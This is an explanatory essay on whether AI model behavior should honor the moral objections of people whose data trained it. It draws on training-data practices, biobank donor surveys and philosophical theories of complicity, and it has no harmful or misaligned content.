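# Should model behavior honor the moral objections of people whose data trained it?

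## How do people's data come to shape what a model does?

AI models learn from material that people made, such as books, forum posts, program code, photographs, voice recordings, medical records, conversations and ratings of answers. A *contributor* is anyone whose material a developer used to train a model, with or without that person's agreement. Some contributors object on moral grounds to a *downstream use*, meaning something people do with the finished model, as distinct from data collection and training. For example, a programmer may not mind that a model learned from his code but object strongly to a political campaign using the model to write advertisements. His objection is a *moral objection* if he judges the use wrong, whether or not it harms him.

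Whether such objections bind anyone is unsettled. Versions of the question arose long before AI, about people who give tissue to research, authors whose works others adapt, and the wishes of the dead. For AI models, the answer depends partly on how developers gather data and what training does to it.

### Who contributes, and how

Most people whose data trains a model never did anything they would recognize as contributing. Developers take text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and also scrape the web themselves, using programs called crawlers that fetch pages automatically. The work of bloggers, forum posters, programmers and many authors enters training data this way. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of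 audio and video. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor interviewed a developer who puts his code online, where it becomes training data, and who calls this kind of participation "passive". A researcher in the same study realized that her research blogs had probably become training data too.

A website's operator can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI says it designed its crawler to respect the file. But the operator controls the file, so someone who posts on another person's forum cannot edit it.

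Other contributors accepted terms of service. OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the company may use chats when users allow it or send in feedback. According to Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, companies increasingly train models on patients' therapy transcripts, often under terms that obscure what will happen to the data. Taylor (2026), in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, reports that from 2021 players of the phone game could opt in to scanning real places with their phones in return for in-game rewards. These players are harder to classify, because their scans could be called gifts or very badly paid work. Fortune (2026)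 reports that 30 billion images from the game now underlie a positioning system with uses in robot delivery.

Some people are paid to contribute data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers, who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. Voice actors record speech under contract for systems that read text aloud.

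Other people donate their data. Wikipedia's editors write without pay, and volunteers gave their health data to UK Biobank, a British research collection. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes a model trained on the records of 400,000 of those volunteers. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases.

Dead authors also contribute training data, and in a few models they account for nearly all of it. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a 1913 knowledge cutoff, pretrained on 54 billion tokens of historical text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses Talkie, a larger model of the same type trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Someone else may also supply a living author's work. OpenAI's partnerships may include access to archives. Anthropic drew part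 of its corpus from physical texts it had acquired, and a company can acquire a printed book without contacting its author.

Many people cannot find out whether their data trained a model. All providers of general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But AIAL, an Irish research group, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the websites it crawls. Disclosure is patchy even among developers who let anyone download their models. In *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Islam and Zaman checked 41 such releases against 24 criteria. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion on the size of the corpus, and three met the one on which subject areas it covers.

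### From corpus to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and filtering out some harmful material. Next comes *pretraining*. A language model is at bottom a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. At the start the numbers are arbitrary and the predictions worthless. The training program shows the model a batch of text, measures how far its predictions were off, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

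new weights = old weights − (small step size × slope of the error on this batch)

This process repeats for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, styles and ways of arguing. For example, the safety report says that a model trained on enough 19th-century English romantic poetry can recognize new poems in that style and write some.

The result, a *base model*, continues text but makes a poor assistant. In *post-training*, developers make it a better one by training it further on examples of the behavior they want. They also collect ratings by having people compare answers, then train the model to give answers of the preferred kind more often. A company's wishes about conduct shape the model most directly at this stage. Anthropic says it aims post-training at producing an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution.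 The constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are examples of *behavior rules*, a developer's published account of how its models should act.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's rules as partly a description of how its models behave and partly a target, and admits that the models do not yet fully match them. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or teach something their writers never intended.

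Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as filters that block some requests, and offers the combined system to customers under a *usage policy*, which sets out what they may do with it. Customers then decide, within those limits, what to use the system for. The downstream use of a contributor's data begins here, perhaps years after the contribution.

### Why nobody has a part of the model to themselves

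The update rule above mixes contributions because every batch adjusts the same weights, by amounts that depend on where earlier batches left them. After millions of steps, no weight in the model belongs to a particular book or forum. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) write in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that standard training entangles all sources, and that several of them may have influenced any given parameter. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) note in *FlexOlmo* that ordinary pretraining offers no way to track or control how individual pieces of data affect the model, so developers must decide once, before training, what to include.

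In FlexOlmo, each dataset owner trains a separate module on their data, and whoever runs the combined model can leave that module out. This design suits an owner who holds a whole collection, such as a news archive. A person with forty comments in the Reddit module has no module of her own, so this method can exclude her comments only by leaving out the whole Reddit module.

Ghosal and colleagues divided their training data much more finely. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Some neurons (the model's small processing units) were active for every article. Each article also activated its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Facts that appeared in only one article tended to be stored in that article's set, while facts repeated across many articles were stored in the shared neurons. Turning off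 an article's set removed most of what the model knew from that article alone but preserved the common knowledge.

That result bears on moral objections, though the study was not designed to examine them. Even with a purpose-built design, a developer can remove only the part of a person's contribution that nobody else also supplied, so the person's share in the model's general command of language remains. Most downstream uses that people object to, such as writing a campaign speech or summarizing a battlefield report, draw on that general command.

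### Four complaints

The contributors interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues complain about different things. Sabrina (all the names are pseudonyms), a volunteer moderator on a platform that supplies training data, complains about *collection*. She sees no option except to leave a community she cares for or let developers have her work. Katie, who used to label data on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, complains about *credit*, because technology companies keep the people who build their datasets out of sight. Complaints about pay belong in the same category. Fiona, a commercial content moderator who had not realized that her work was training an AI system, complains about *harm to herself*. Her job required her to watch gruesome videos from the war in her home country, and she describes nightmares and insomnia among her colleagues.

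The remaining complaint is also Katie's. A task tagging photographs of border crossings stopped her when it occurred to her that her labels "could be used for something that I personally didn't agree with". The downstream use of her work troubled her. Nobody had scraped anything from her, the work was paid, and she mentions no injury to herself from the pictures.

The researchers interviewed twelve people and found some of them through advocacy mailing lists, so the interviews cannot show how common any of these complaints is. However, the interviews are evidence that one person can hold two of the complaints separately.

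Only the complaint about downstream use bears on how a model should behave, and remedies for the other complaints tend not to address it. Paying Katie more would not have changed what the photographs were for. Agreement to the training does not settle the matter either. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) imagine a voice actor who records speech for a system and expressly permits its use for audiobooks. The same model could later produce a political endorsement in the actor's voice. The actor agreed to the recording and the training but could not have foreseen everything the model might generate.

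### Four things an objector might demand

A *claim* is a demand that somebody else has a duty to meet, unlike a preference, which they may ignore. Saying that contributors' objections "matter" doesn't specify what kind of claim, if any, they have. The possibilities differ considerably, and an invented case helps distinguish them.

A pacifist poet has published her poems on her own website for twenty years. A crawler collected them, and they became part of the training corpus of a general-purpose model. A defense ministry now uses that model to draft briefings on air operations. No line in the briefings resembles her work. If her poems come to 60,000 tokens, they make up at most six billionths of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens or more. She learns of the briefings from a newspaper and thinks it wrong that her poems had any part in them.

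She might make a *claim to removal*, demanding that the developer leave her poems out of the next model or take them out of this one. Taking them out means retraining the model or using some form of unlearning, which changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. If she succeeded, she would no longer have a connection with the briefings, but the ministry would go on receiving them at the same quality.

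A *claim to a veto* is a demand that the model not draft military briefings at all. Since no part of the model is hers to switch off, the developer could meet this demand only by stopping everyone from using the model this way. This is by far the most demanding of the four claims, and if she has it, it is hard to see why millions of other contributors would not.

Suppose instead that she has a *claim to be weighed*. Then, when the developer decides how the model treats military requests, it must count her objection as a reason against helping and weigh it against the reasons in favor, such as the safety of soldiers or civilians. The developer may still decide against her, and it wrongs her only if it gives her objection less weight than it deserves.

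Or she might have a *claim to be heard*, a claim to take part in making the decision, in person or through a representative. Her objection can be weighed without her being heard, and she can be heard without it being weighed. For example, a developer could read a survey of poets and give pacifist objections real weight without ever asking her anything. An assembly could also let her speak for an hour and then vote as it would have anyway.

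### Where a rule can sit

Suppose the developer decides to do something for her. It has three places to put a rule.

A developer can regulate *what data go in*, for instance by excluding the work of anyone who objects to military use. It can regulate *who may use the model and for what*, through a usage policy that bars defense ministries as customers or limits them to logistics. Or it can regulate *what the model does*, so that the model declines to draft a briefing on air strikes no matter who asks, or helps with some parts of the work and refuses others.

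Anthropic's system card covers all three within two pages: the crawler and other data sources, the training toward the constitution, and the usage policy. It also shows that access rules can vary while the model stays the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but the public gets the version with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations get the more permissive one. OpenAI similarly separates its Model Spec, which describes the model, from its usage policies, which set out what it expects of users.

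A contributor who asks for removal is making a claim about data. The developer could honor a veto through the usage policy or the model's refusals, and a contributor could ask to have their objection weighed, or to be heard, when the company writes any of the three rules. Whether model behavior should honor moral objections is mainly a question about what the model will and will not do when someone makes a request. A refusal affects the person asking, who may be a staff officer with a deadline and has probably never heard of the poet.

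## Do people care how their contributions are used when the use does not harm them?

People who give blood or tissue to medical research are in much the same position as the invented pacifist poet. A *biobank* collects samples and health records from many donors and supplies them to researchers, often for projects nobody had thought of when the donors gave them. It removes names and other identifying details first, so a study that uses a donor's cells rarely affects her. Research regulations exist mainly to protect people from harm, and by that standard she has little reason to object.

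Some donors object to uses that do not harm them. A woman who gave tissue for cancer research may be dismayed to learn that it helped someone improve an abortion drug. Bioethicists call this a *non-welfare interest*, meaning a moral, religious or cultural concern about what others do with a donation, apart from any risk to the donor. If she feared that an insurer would see her genetic data, she would have a welfare interest. Katie, the data labeler who balked at tagging photographs of border crossings, had a non-welfare interest in how her labels were used.

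### Objections that came late

De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, describe two cases in which people objected only after researchers had used their samples. In the first, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for work on diabetes. The wording of the consent covered any "behavioral/medical" research. The tribe later discovered that researchers had also searched the samples for genetic causes of schizophrenia, and its members were offended and angry. De Vries and colleagues observe that arguably no harm would have come to them if they had never found out. On this reading, the Havasupai had cared all along about what researchers did with their blood, but nobody knew because nobody had asked. However, the case may also involve ordinary harm, because a published link between the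 tribe and schizophrenia could have stigmatized its members.

The second case comes from Texas, where the state health department routinely takes spots of blood from newborn babies. Parents learned that researchers were using the spots without their knowledge or consent. They were more upset to hear that the researchers could connect a child's genetic information with other personal information the state held. They sued and won, and the state destroyed more than 5 million samples. Privacy and the absence of any consent explain much of that anger, so the case is weaker evidence about moral objections to particular kinds of research. It does show that a late objection can deprive researchers of far more than the objectors' own samples, since very few of the affected families can have taken part in the suit.

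### Seven "even if" questions

Two angry groups can't show how common such concerns are. In June 2014, a team at two Michigan universities surveyed a sample of the US population about them. *Moral concerns and the willingness to donate to a research biobank* (Tomlinson, De Vries et al., 2015) reports the main results, and De Vries and colleagues analyzed them in more detail a year later. The respondents came from a survey company's panel, which the company recruits by picking home addresses at random. The company contacted 2,654 panel members, and 1,599 (about 60%) gave usable answers.

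Respondents read a description of an imaginary biobank that asks for *blanket consent*, a one-time permission for any future use that the biobank allows. A committee would check that each study was well designed, protected donors' privacy and would help society. After a quiz on the description, respondents rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 6, that they would donate on these terms. Sixty-eight percent gave a rating of 4 or more, which the researchers counted as willing to donate.

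Respondents then received a warning that some research might conflict with some donors' religious, cultural or philosophical beliefs, followed by seven scenarios in random order. For each scenario, they rated whether they would still give blanket consent "even if" researchers might use their samples in that way.

| What researchers might do with the sample | Willing to donate | Change from 68% |
|---|---|---|
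| Make stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% | +2.1 points |
| Grow human organs in pigs for transplant | 64.2% | −3.8 |
| Study the evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% | −4.0 |
| Look for genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% | −9.9 |
| Create vaccines against bioweapons, which might mean developing such weapons | 56.5% | −11.5 |
| Develop patents and earn profits for companies | 55.2% | −12.8 |
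| Develop safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% | −18.5 |

Every fall was statistically significant, and the small rise for stem cells was not.

Of the 1,083 people who were willing at the start, 762 (70.4%) became unwilling in at least one scenario. No single scenario lowered the share of people willing to contribute to the biobank by more than 19 points, but different uses put off different people. The other 321, a fifth of the full sample, stayed willing through all seven scenarios.

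Some objections came from the groups one would expect. In the abortion scenario, the odds of donating were less than a tenth as high among respondents who thought abortion should always be illegal as among those who thought it should always be legal, after adjusting for other differences. Black respondents were less willing than white respondents to donate in the pig-organ and violence-gene scenarios. But neither political outlook nor views on abortion predicted who would object to patents or bioweapons. Of the seven scenarios, these two are the closest to common worries about AI because they involve company profits and weapons.

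Not all seven scenarios isolate a non-welfare interest. A donor who won't help companies earn profits may object on principle to commerce in human tissue, or may think she deserves a share, which is a complaint about pay. The violence-gene question included the possibility that a discovery might increase prejudice against some racial and ethnic groups, so a member of such a group could refuse out of self-protection. The abortion and bioweapons scenarios isolate it better, because it is hard to see what the donor personally stands to lose.

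The researchers checked all of the scenarios with a biobank researcher, who confirmed that people could do such work with donated samples or the associated data, according to The Conversation's *Americans want a say in what happens to their donated blood*. Some of this work has already happened. For example, scientists have used human embryos from biobanks to confirm how mifepristone, a drug that induces miscarriage, works.

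### What kind of permission do people want?

A biobank can ask for permission in several ways, and writers name them inconsistently. Some use *blanket consent* for permission with no oversight and *broad consent* for permission under which a committee reviews the uses, while others treat the two terms as the same. At the other extreme, *study-by-study consent* requires the biobank to contact every donor about every project. *Consent by category* lets donors rule out certain kinds of research in advance and leaves the rest to the biobank. *Dynamic consent* gives donors an online account where they can follow what happens to their samples and change their choices. Some bioethicists have also proposed *consent for governance*, in which donors agree to rules on privacy, oversight and the sharing of benefits, and researchers may then run any study that follows those rules.

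Respondents to the 2014 survey also judged five policies, and De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) report their answers in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*.

| Policy | Unacceptable | Worst of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Blanket consent with a caution that some research may raise moral concerns | 28.1% | 4.2% |
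| Blanket consent with information on current projects and an option to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Blanket consent with limits by category | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| Study-by-study consent | 43.0% | 45.0% |

Respondents disliked both extremes, blanket consent and study-by-study consent. The mildest change to blanket consent was a caution, which tells donors before they decide that some of the research may trouble them but gives them no new power over their samples. Surprisingly, fewer people rejected the caution than rejected the right to rule out whole categories of research. Respondents were told that this right would leave less money for research, and they seem to have taken that seriously. Many apparently wanted fair warning more than control. Those who wanted more than a warning tended to have the most objections. Respondents who called blanket consent the worst policy had refused in an average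 of 3.6 of the seven scenarios, compared with 2.1 for those who called study-by-study consent the worst.

People's answers to such questions depend heavily on what other options they have. De Vries and colleagues cite a review of American research in which slight majorities accepted broad consent when it was the only choice, but only a minority favored it when they could pick something else. There are exceptions. *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a review of the ethics of biospecimens, summarizes an Iowa study in which broad consent was the most popular option, chosen by 54% of focus group members and 41% of people surveyed by telephone. Most of those surveyed were white, female and well off. *Fair Shares and Sharing Fairly* (Joly, Dalpé and colleagues, 2015) found that over half of its respondents in Canada preferred to give one general consent. These mixed results fit the conclusion of another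 review, *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, that the public has reached no consensus on consent.

People can be uneasy about broad consent even after thinking it through. De Vries, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Biobanks and the Moral Concerns of Donors*, brought 180 people together for three deliberations, where they heard talks by experts on biobanks and ethics and discussed them in small groups. The participants came away with a sophisticated understanding of how hard it is to accommodate donors while promoting useful research. In a separate comparison, researchers randomly assigned people to deliberate, to read written materials, or to do neither. Those who deliberated were less likely afterwards to accept either broad consent or study-by-study consent, and more likely to prefer one of the alternatives.

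Donors who have lived with broad consent for years can take a very different view. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, held twelve focus groups with 94 volunteers from UK Biobank. The volunteers mostly did not want to be asked for consent again. They thought repeated requests would waste money and drive volunteers away, and that the biobank could judge what was ethical better than they could. One said of controversial research, "leave it up to them, it's their job".

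There are reasons to discount this a little. The participants were keen enough to attend unpaid, a UK Biobank employee attended every session to answer questions, and UK Biobank is among the authors' affiliations. The discussion also focused on whether researchers could use tissue samples linked to medical records, which few people find shocking. Barn (2025), in *Consent and its discontents*, argues that UK Biobank's volunteers may not know what they agreed to, because its leaflets explained health research through examples of disease and treatment. Approved users have included insurers training algorithms to predict risk. Research on the genetics of cognitive ability that used the data has since contributed to commercial tests that score IVF embryos for predicted intelligence. Barn thinks many volunteers would not have agreed to that. Barn relies on documents and project lists rather than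 interviews, so this remains a conjecture about what the volunteers think. But one reason participants gave Thompson and colleagues for trusting UK Biobank was the absence of any scandal, and they might lose that trust if they learned about the embryo tests.

### Does asking create the objection?

Before respondents in 2014 saw the seven scenarios, they read that some research might conflict with people's beliefs. Someone who had never thought about the matter could take this as a hint that she ought to object to something. If so, some of the objections recorded in the survey were a result of its wording.

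The stem cell scenario counts against this worry, because respondents read the same warning and the same "even if" wording, yet their willingness did not fall. The format alone therefore does not make people refuse, and the drops of 10 points or more must be due in good part to what the other scenarios described. A better test would show some respondents only harmless uses, in the same format, and compare them with the rest.

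*Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025) reports a Japanese online survey of 326 people about brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells that resemble parts of a human brain. Ninety-one percent had never heard of them. After reading an introduction, respondents were asked whether they would donate cells to an institution that would decide for itself how to use them and might make organoids. Only 15% were willing, 36% refused, 37% said it would depend, and the rest did not know. Of the refusers who gave reasons, 34 wanted to be told what the research was for, 22 disliked not knowing what would happen to their cells, and 19 did not want to leave the decision entirely to researchers.

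Kataoka and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of this was about brain organoids. They had no comparison group that read about broad consent but not about organoids, and in another recent Japanese survey fewer than a quarter of respondents preferred broad consent for biobanks in general. Kataoka and colleagues also recruited their respondents through a crowdsourcing site, and the sample had too many people in their forties and too many graduates to represent Japan's population.

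But their results also suggest that details can remove an objection. Seventy-eight people said they would not donate cells for organoid research at all. When the next question asked which purposes they would donate for, from a list that included treatments for brain diseases, only 34 people in the whole sample chose none. So at least 44 of the 78 who had refused chose a purpose they would donate for.

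If asking people created some of their objections, whether that discredits the objections depends on how it happened. An objection should count for little if the questionnaire nudged the respondent into it, but if she objects because she learned a relevant fact, as the Havasupai did, the objection is as much hers as any other. Objections based on false beliefs are harder to judge. Some people may fear, for example, that an organoid could inherit the donor's memories. Kataoka and colleagues hold that donors may refuse even on unfounded grounds. That is easy to accept when a laboratory loses one blood sample, and much harder if the refusal would limit what everyone else can do.

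### What people do when the choice is real

Refusing in a survey is different from refusing an actual request to donate. De Vries and colleagues concede that their respondents were "hypothetical donors", but they doubt that real decisions are a purer measure, because a patient in a clinic may feel pressure to agree or may give up on a long consent form.

The best evidence on real choices comes from Australia. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) examined the decisions of 18,212 people who took a genetic test before having children. They could give broad consent to later research or open an optional page to choose who could use their samples and data, and for what. Only 23.5% made detailed choices. Of those who did, 78.2% allowed universities to use their material and 59.2% allowed governments, but only 33.7%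 allowed companies. Fewer than a third of them agreed to everything.

These figures can support either side. About two-thirds of the people who answered the question about companies withheld permission, but they make up about 16% of everyone in the project because most participants never reached the question. The website's design had a lot to do with that. More than nine in ten of the website users who made no choices had never opened the page. In a pilot phase, 132 people enrolled with a researcher beside them and the questions in front of them, and all of them made choices. The lack of answers from most participants is therefore poor evidence that they didn't care. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it cited a rarely used opt-out setting as proof that its users don't mind.

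Haas and colleagues also found that few participants used dynamic consent to revise their choices, though they could log back in and do so for as long as the study ran. Among website users who had made choices, 6.7% ever changed them, and most of the changes came within an hour of the first answer. Yet 57.5% of those who made detailed choices asked to be notified every time someone shared their data, which fits the American preference for warning over control.

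People who refuse to let companies use their data may not be objecting on moral grounds. *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance* describes interviews in Australia in which some supporters of a national store of genetic data said their consent would depend on whether a company was advancing human health or just making money. Others may have been thinking of their privacy.

Many people who dislike a use are still willing to donate. *Do People Care What's Done with Their Biobanked Samples?* (Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner, 2014), an earlier survey of 683 Michigan residents, found that more than 85% remained willing to donate leftover samples after reading about projects that might trouble them, though some of them became less confident in their decision. In the national survey, more than half of respondents remained willing in every scenario except abortion, where just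 under half did. For most people, other reasons to donate, such as the hope of curing a disease, can outweigh their objection to a use.

### Writers, artists and designers

Researchers have studied this much less among people whose work trains AI models. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 North American novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers. Some wanted to know what project they were joining. One poet compared it to having work chosen for an exhibition, where an artist would want to know what the show was about. Another said knowing the end result would make opting in much more attractive.

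Others were pleased. A professional novelist who had never used a language model was delighted to have influenced how the machine thinks and called it "my place in history". Several writers felt that literature has always grown by borrowing and that they shouldn't stop others from borrowing their work. Two were keen to contribute because their racial identities are under-represented in both publishing and the models' output.

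When the writers attached conditions to particular uses, the conditions often concerned their own interests. A fantasy novelist would have considered consenting if nobody could use the model to write competing novels. But several writers said they would gladly help a model that supported literacy or taught people who had no other access to education. This is also a non-welfare interest, and it counts in favor of contributing. The biobank surveys, which listed troubling uses, were not designed to detect interests that favor contributing.

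Few of the writers expected anyone to honor such conditions. The fantasy novelist thought that people would lie about what they were writing. Others pointed to the many small models that anyone can now release, and some did not trust technology companies to keep a promise. The size of the training data also made some writers feel they had less of a stake. One felt like "a little drop of water in a huge ocean", and another found it hard to feel slighted over such a small contribution.

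The larger surveys that Gero and colleagues cite are about other complaints. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, surveyed 2,400 of its members in late 2023 and found that almost all of them opposed training AI on their work without permission. In a survey of more than 400 visual artists, most wanted developers to disclose their training data, and respondents worried about what AI would do to their industry. Someone can hold all these views without having an opinion about what people should use a model for.

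Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*. Almost all of them wanted companies to ask before training on their work. A product designer in France also objected to a specific political use, saying he would be furious if a far-right group made images with a model trained on his designs. He and some others did not want any credit, because it would tie their names to output they could not control. Crediting artists, a remedy campaigners often propose, would therefore have made this objection worse.

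The same designer did not much mind what happened to the work he did for his employer, but he did care what happened to his personal projects. Several interviewees made this distinction, and some thought the company was entitled to use whatever they produced on company time.

One designer's anger is weak evidence, and interviews with 20 or 33 people cannot show how many contributors would object to a political campaign or an army using a model. To find out, researchers could build on the 2014 survey and ask people whose text, pictures or scans trained a model whether they would still agree if a party used it to write attack advertisements or an army used it to plan air strikes. They should also ask about a few harmless uses for comparison.

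### What carries over from biobanks

It is unclear whether people would feel about their forum posts as they do about their blood. De Vries and colleagues see no reason why moral concerns about samples should not extend to data, and the UK Biobank volunteers drew little distinction between the two. But *Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement in Korea's national project*, a study of a Korean biobank, reports that respondents were fairly relaxed about sharing personal data with a delivery company and more cautious about medical uses of their biological data. Those questions were about leaks rather than morals. Still, a crawler collects many kinds of writing, and a person may care a great deal about her poems but not at all about her product reviews.

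Trust also differs between biobanks and technology companies. In the 2014 survey, people with a favorable attitude toward medical research were more willing to donate in all seven scenarios, including the most disturbing ones. Biobanks can benefit from that goodwill. Many of the writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed had very little goodwill toward technology companies, so objections to uses of AI might be more common than the biobank figures suggest.

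The practical differences are larger. Biobank donors have usually had a chance to refuse, although the Texas parents did not. Most people whose writing trained a model never had that chance. Donors can also find out roughly what research they are contributing to. UK Biobank exists to support health research, has a committee for contentious requests and publishes a list of projects, though only after approving them. A general-purpose model has no comparable mission, and people put it to new uses every minute, too many for any contributor to read through.

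If a volunteer withdraws from a biobank, it can destroy her stored sample. But Barn points out that a volunteer who leaves UK Biobank cannot remove her data from finished studies or from copies that researchers already hold. A trained model is like a finished study in this respect, except that people keep using the model for new purposes.

The biobank surveys also covered a milder kind of refusal than the one that matters for model behavior. A donor who objects to bioweapons research can withhold her own blood, and the study can go ahead with other people's. She need not believe that the research should stop, or even that donating would make her complicit in it. The pacifist poet doesn't have this option, because no developer can keep her poems out of the military briefings and leave them in everything else. The respondents who dropped out at the bioweapons question in 2014 were deciding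 about their own samples, and they were not asked whether they thought they had a right to decide about anyone else's.

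## What could turn an objection into a claim on others?

The pacifist poet needs an argument for her objection because she wants a company to deny a defense ministry help with its briefings. A donor who withholds her own blood from a study doesn't need one, since the researchers had no claim to it.

Her most natural argument is about *complicity*, which is moral involvement in a wrong that someone else commits, through a contribution to it. Step by step, it runs:

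1. It is wrong to use the model for briefings on air operations.
2. The developer made the model partly from my poems, so this use involves me in the wrong.
3. I have a claim not to be involved in wrongs against my will.
4. So the developer owes me restraint, and must keep the model away from such work.

People who argue this way rarely state step 1, but much of the argument depends on it. If the briefings are permissible, the poet isn't complicit in any wrong, however sincerely she believes she is. If they are wrong, the developer already has a reason to refuse because of what it owes the people being bombed, and her poems add little to that reason. Her objection could make the most difference where reasonable people disagree about whether the use is permissible and nobody can settle who is right.

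Courts sometimes defer to objectors in such cases. *Complicity in the Violation of Moral Imperatives* (2022), an essay on a legal blog, describes this as a way of respecting a person's moral code. In its example, the city of Philadelphia paid Catholic Social Services to screen foster parents and forbade discrimination by sexual orientation. The US Supreme Court held that the city could not compel the agency to consider same-sex couples. But that ruling excused the agency from something the city had told it to do, whereas the poet, whom nobody has told to do anything, wants to limit what other people do.

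### Can someone be complicit without knowing it?

The philosopher Christopher Kutz tried to explain how people can be accountable for harms that would have happened without them. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person is accountable for a wrong that others do when she intentionally participates in it. She is then accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make". She is connected to the group by a *participatory intention*, an intention to do her part in a joint project. For example, friends having a picnic each do their part when one buys wine and another buys cheese.

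One of Kutz's cases resembles the poet's. Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on Defense Department-funded technology that will probably go into weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz rejects this excuse because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. He takes the same view of an engineer who keeps designing control modules for a company despite having reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines.

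The poet, by contrast, is not accountable under Kutz's principle, because her poems make sense without the model and she never meant them as part of anything the developer or the ministry was doing. Katie, the data labeler who balked at photographs of border crossings, would have been much closer to Miriam if she had understood the project and kept working on it.

Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves about their work without discomfort. She asks instead whether a person's account of their job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution they work for. Her test may apply to more employees, but it doesn't apply to the poet, who has no job at either institution.

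Lepora and Goodin require less for complicity than Kutz does. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), a person can be complicit without joining the wrongdoers or sharing their purpose. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for complicity. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The person must know, or be at fault for not knowing, that she is contributing. She must also know, or be at fault for not knowing, that the act she contributes to is wrong.

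*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, gives their measure of how much blame a contributor bears:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on how voluntary the act was and on what the person knew. If responsibility is zero, both terms are zero, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint bears no blame, however much he contributed. The summary still counts him as complicit, which is hard to reconcile with the book's condition that the contribution not be involuntary. The poet is blameless on either reading. She chose to publish, but a crawler took the poems without her knowledge, when she had no reason to expect they would help draft a military briefing.

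Reading about the briefings in the newspaper doesn't make her earlier posting a knowing act, and she cannot take the poems back. But if she posts a new poem on the same open page next week, expecting a crawler to collect it, she comes much closer to meeting the three conditions. That gives her a reason to stop posting or to block crawlers. She has a complaint against the developer only if avoiding complicity would mean giving up something she shouldn't have to, such as most of her readers.

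She also can't take only the parts of each theory that suit her. Kutz ignores the size of a contribution but requires an intention to take part. Lepora and Goodin require no such intention, but on their measure a tiny contribution brings very little blame. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, comes closest to what she needs by extending Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, whether or not they have any causal effect, but she didn't participate knowingly. An unwilling contributor can be complicit, such as someone who keeps labeling photographs under protest, but an unwitting contributor who had no reason to suspect anything is not.

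### Is being made an instrument a separate wrong?

Most people would still hate to learn that they had played a part, even a blameless one. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Suppose someone had tampered with the brakes. The child is wronged far more, but the driver has a complaint too, because the saboteur made him kill the child.

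If the poet's complaint is like the driver's, it doesn't require her to be complicit. It draws on Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains why the rule is hard to apply. Using people is often fine, as when a passenger uses a bus driver to get across town. A runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing benefits from the stranger without using her. On one account, using a person means intentionally doing something to or with her for some end, and intending her presence or participation to help achieve it. The entry leaves open whether using someone's cells or online activity counts as using *her*. If it does, the rule applies to biobanks and technology companies.

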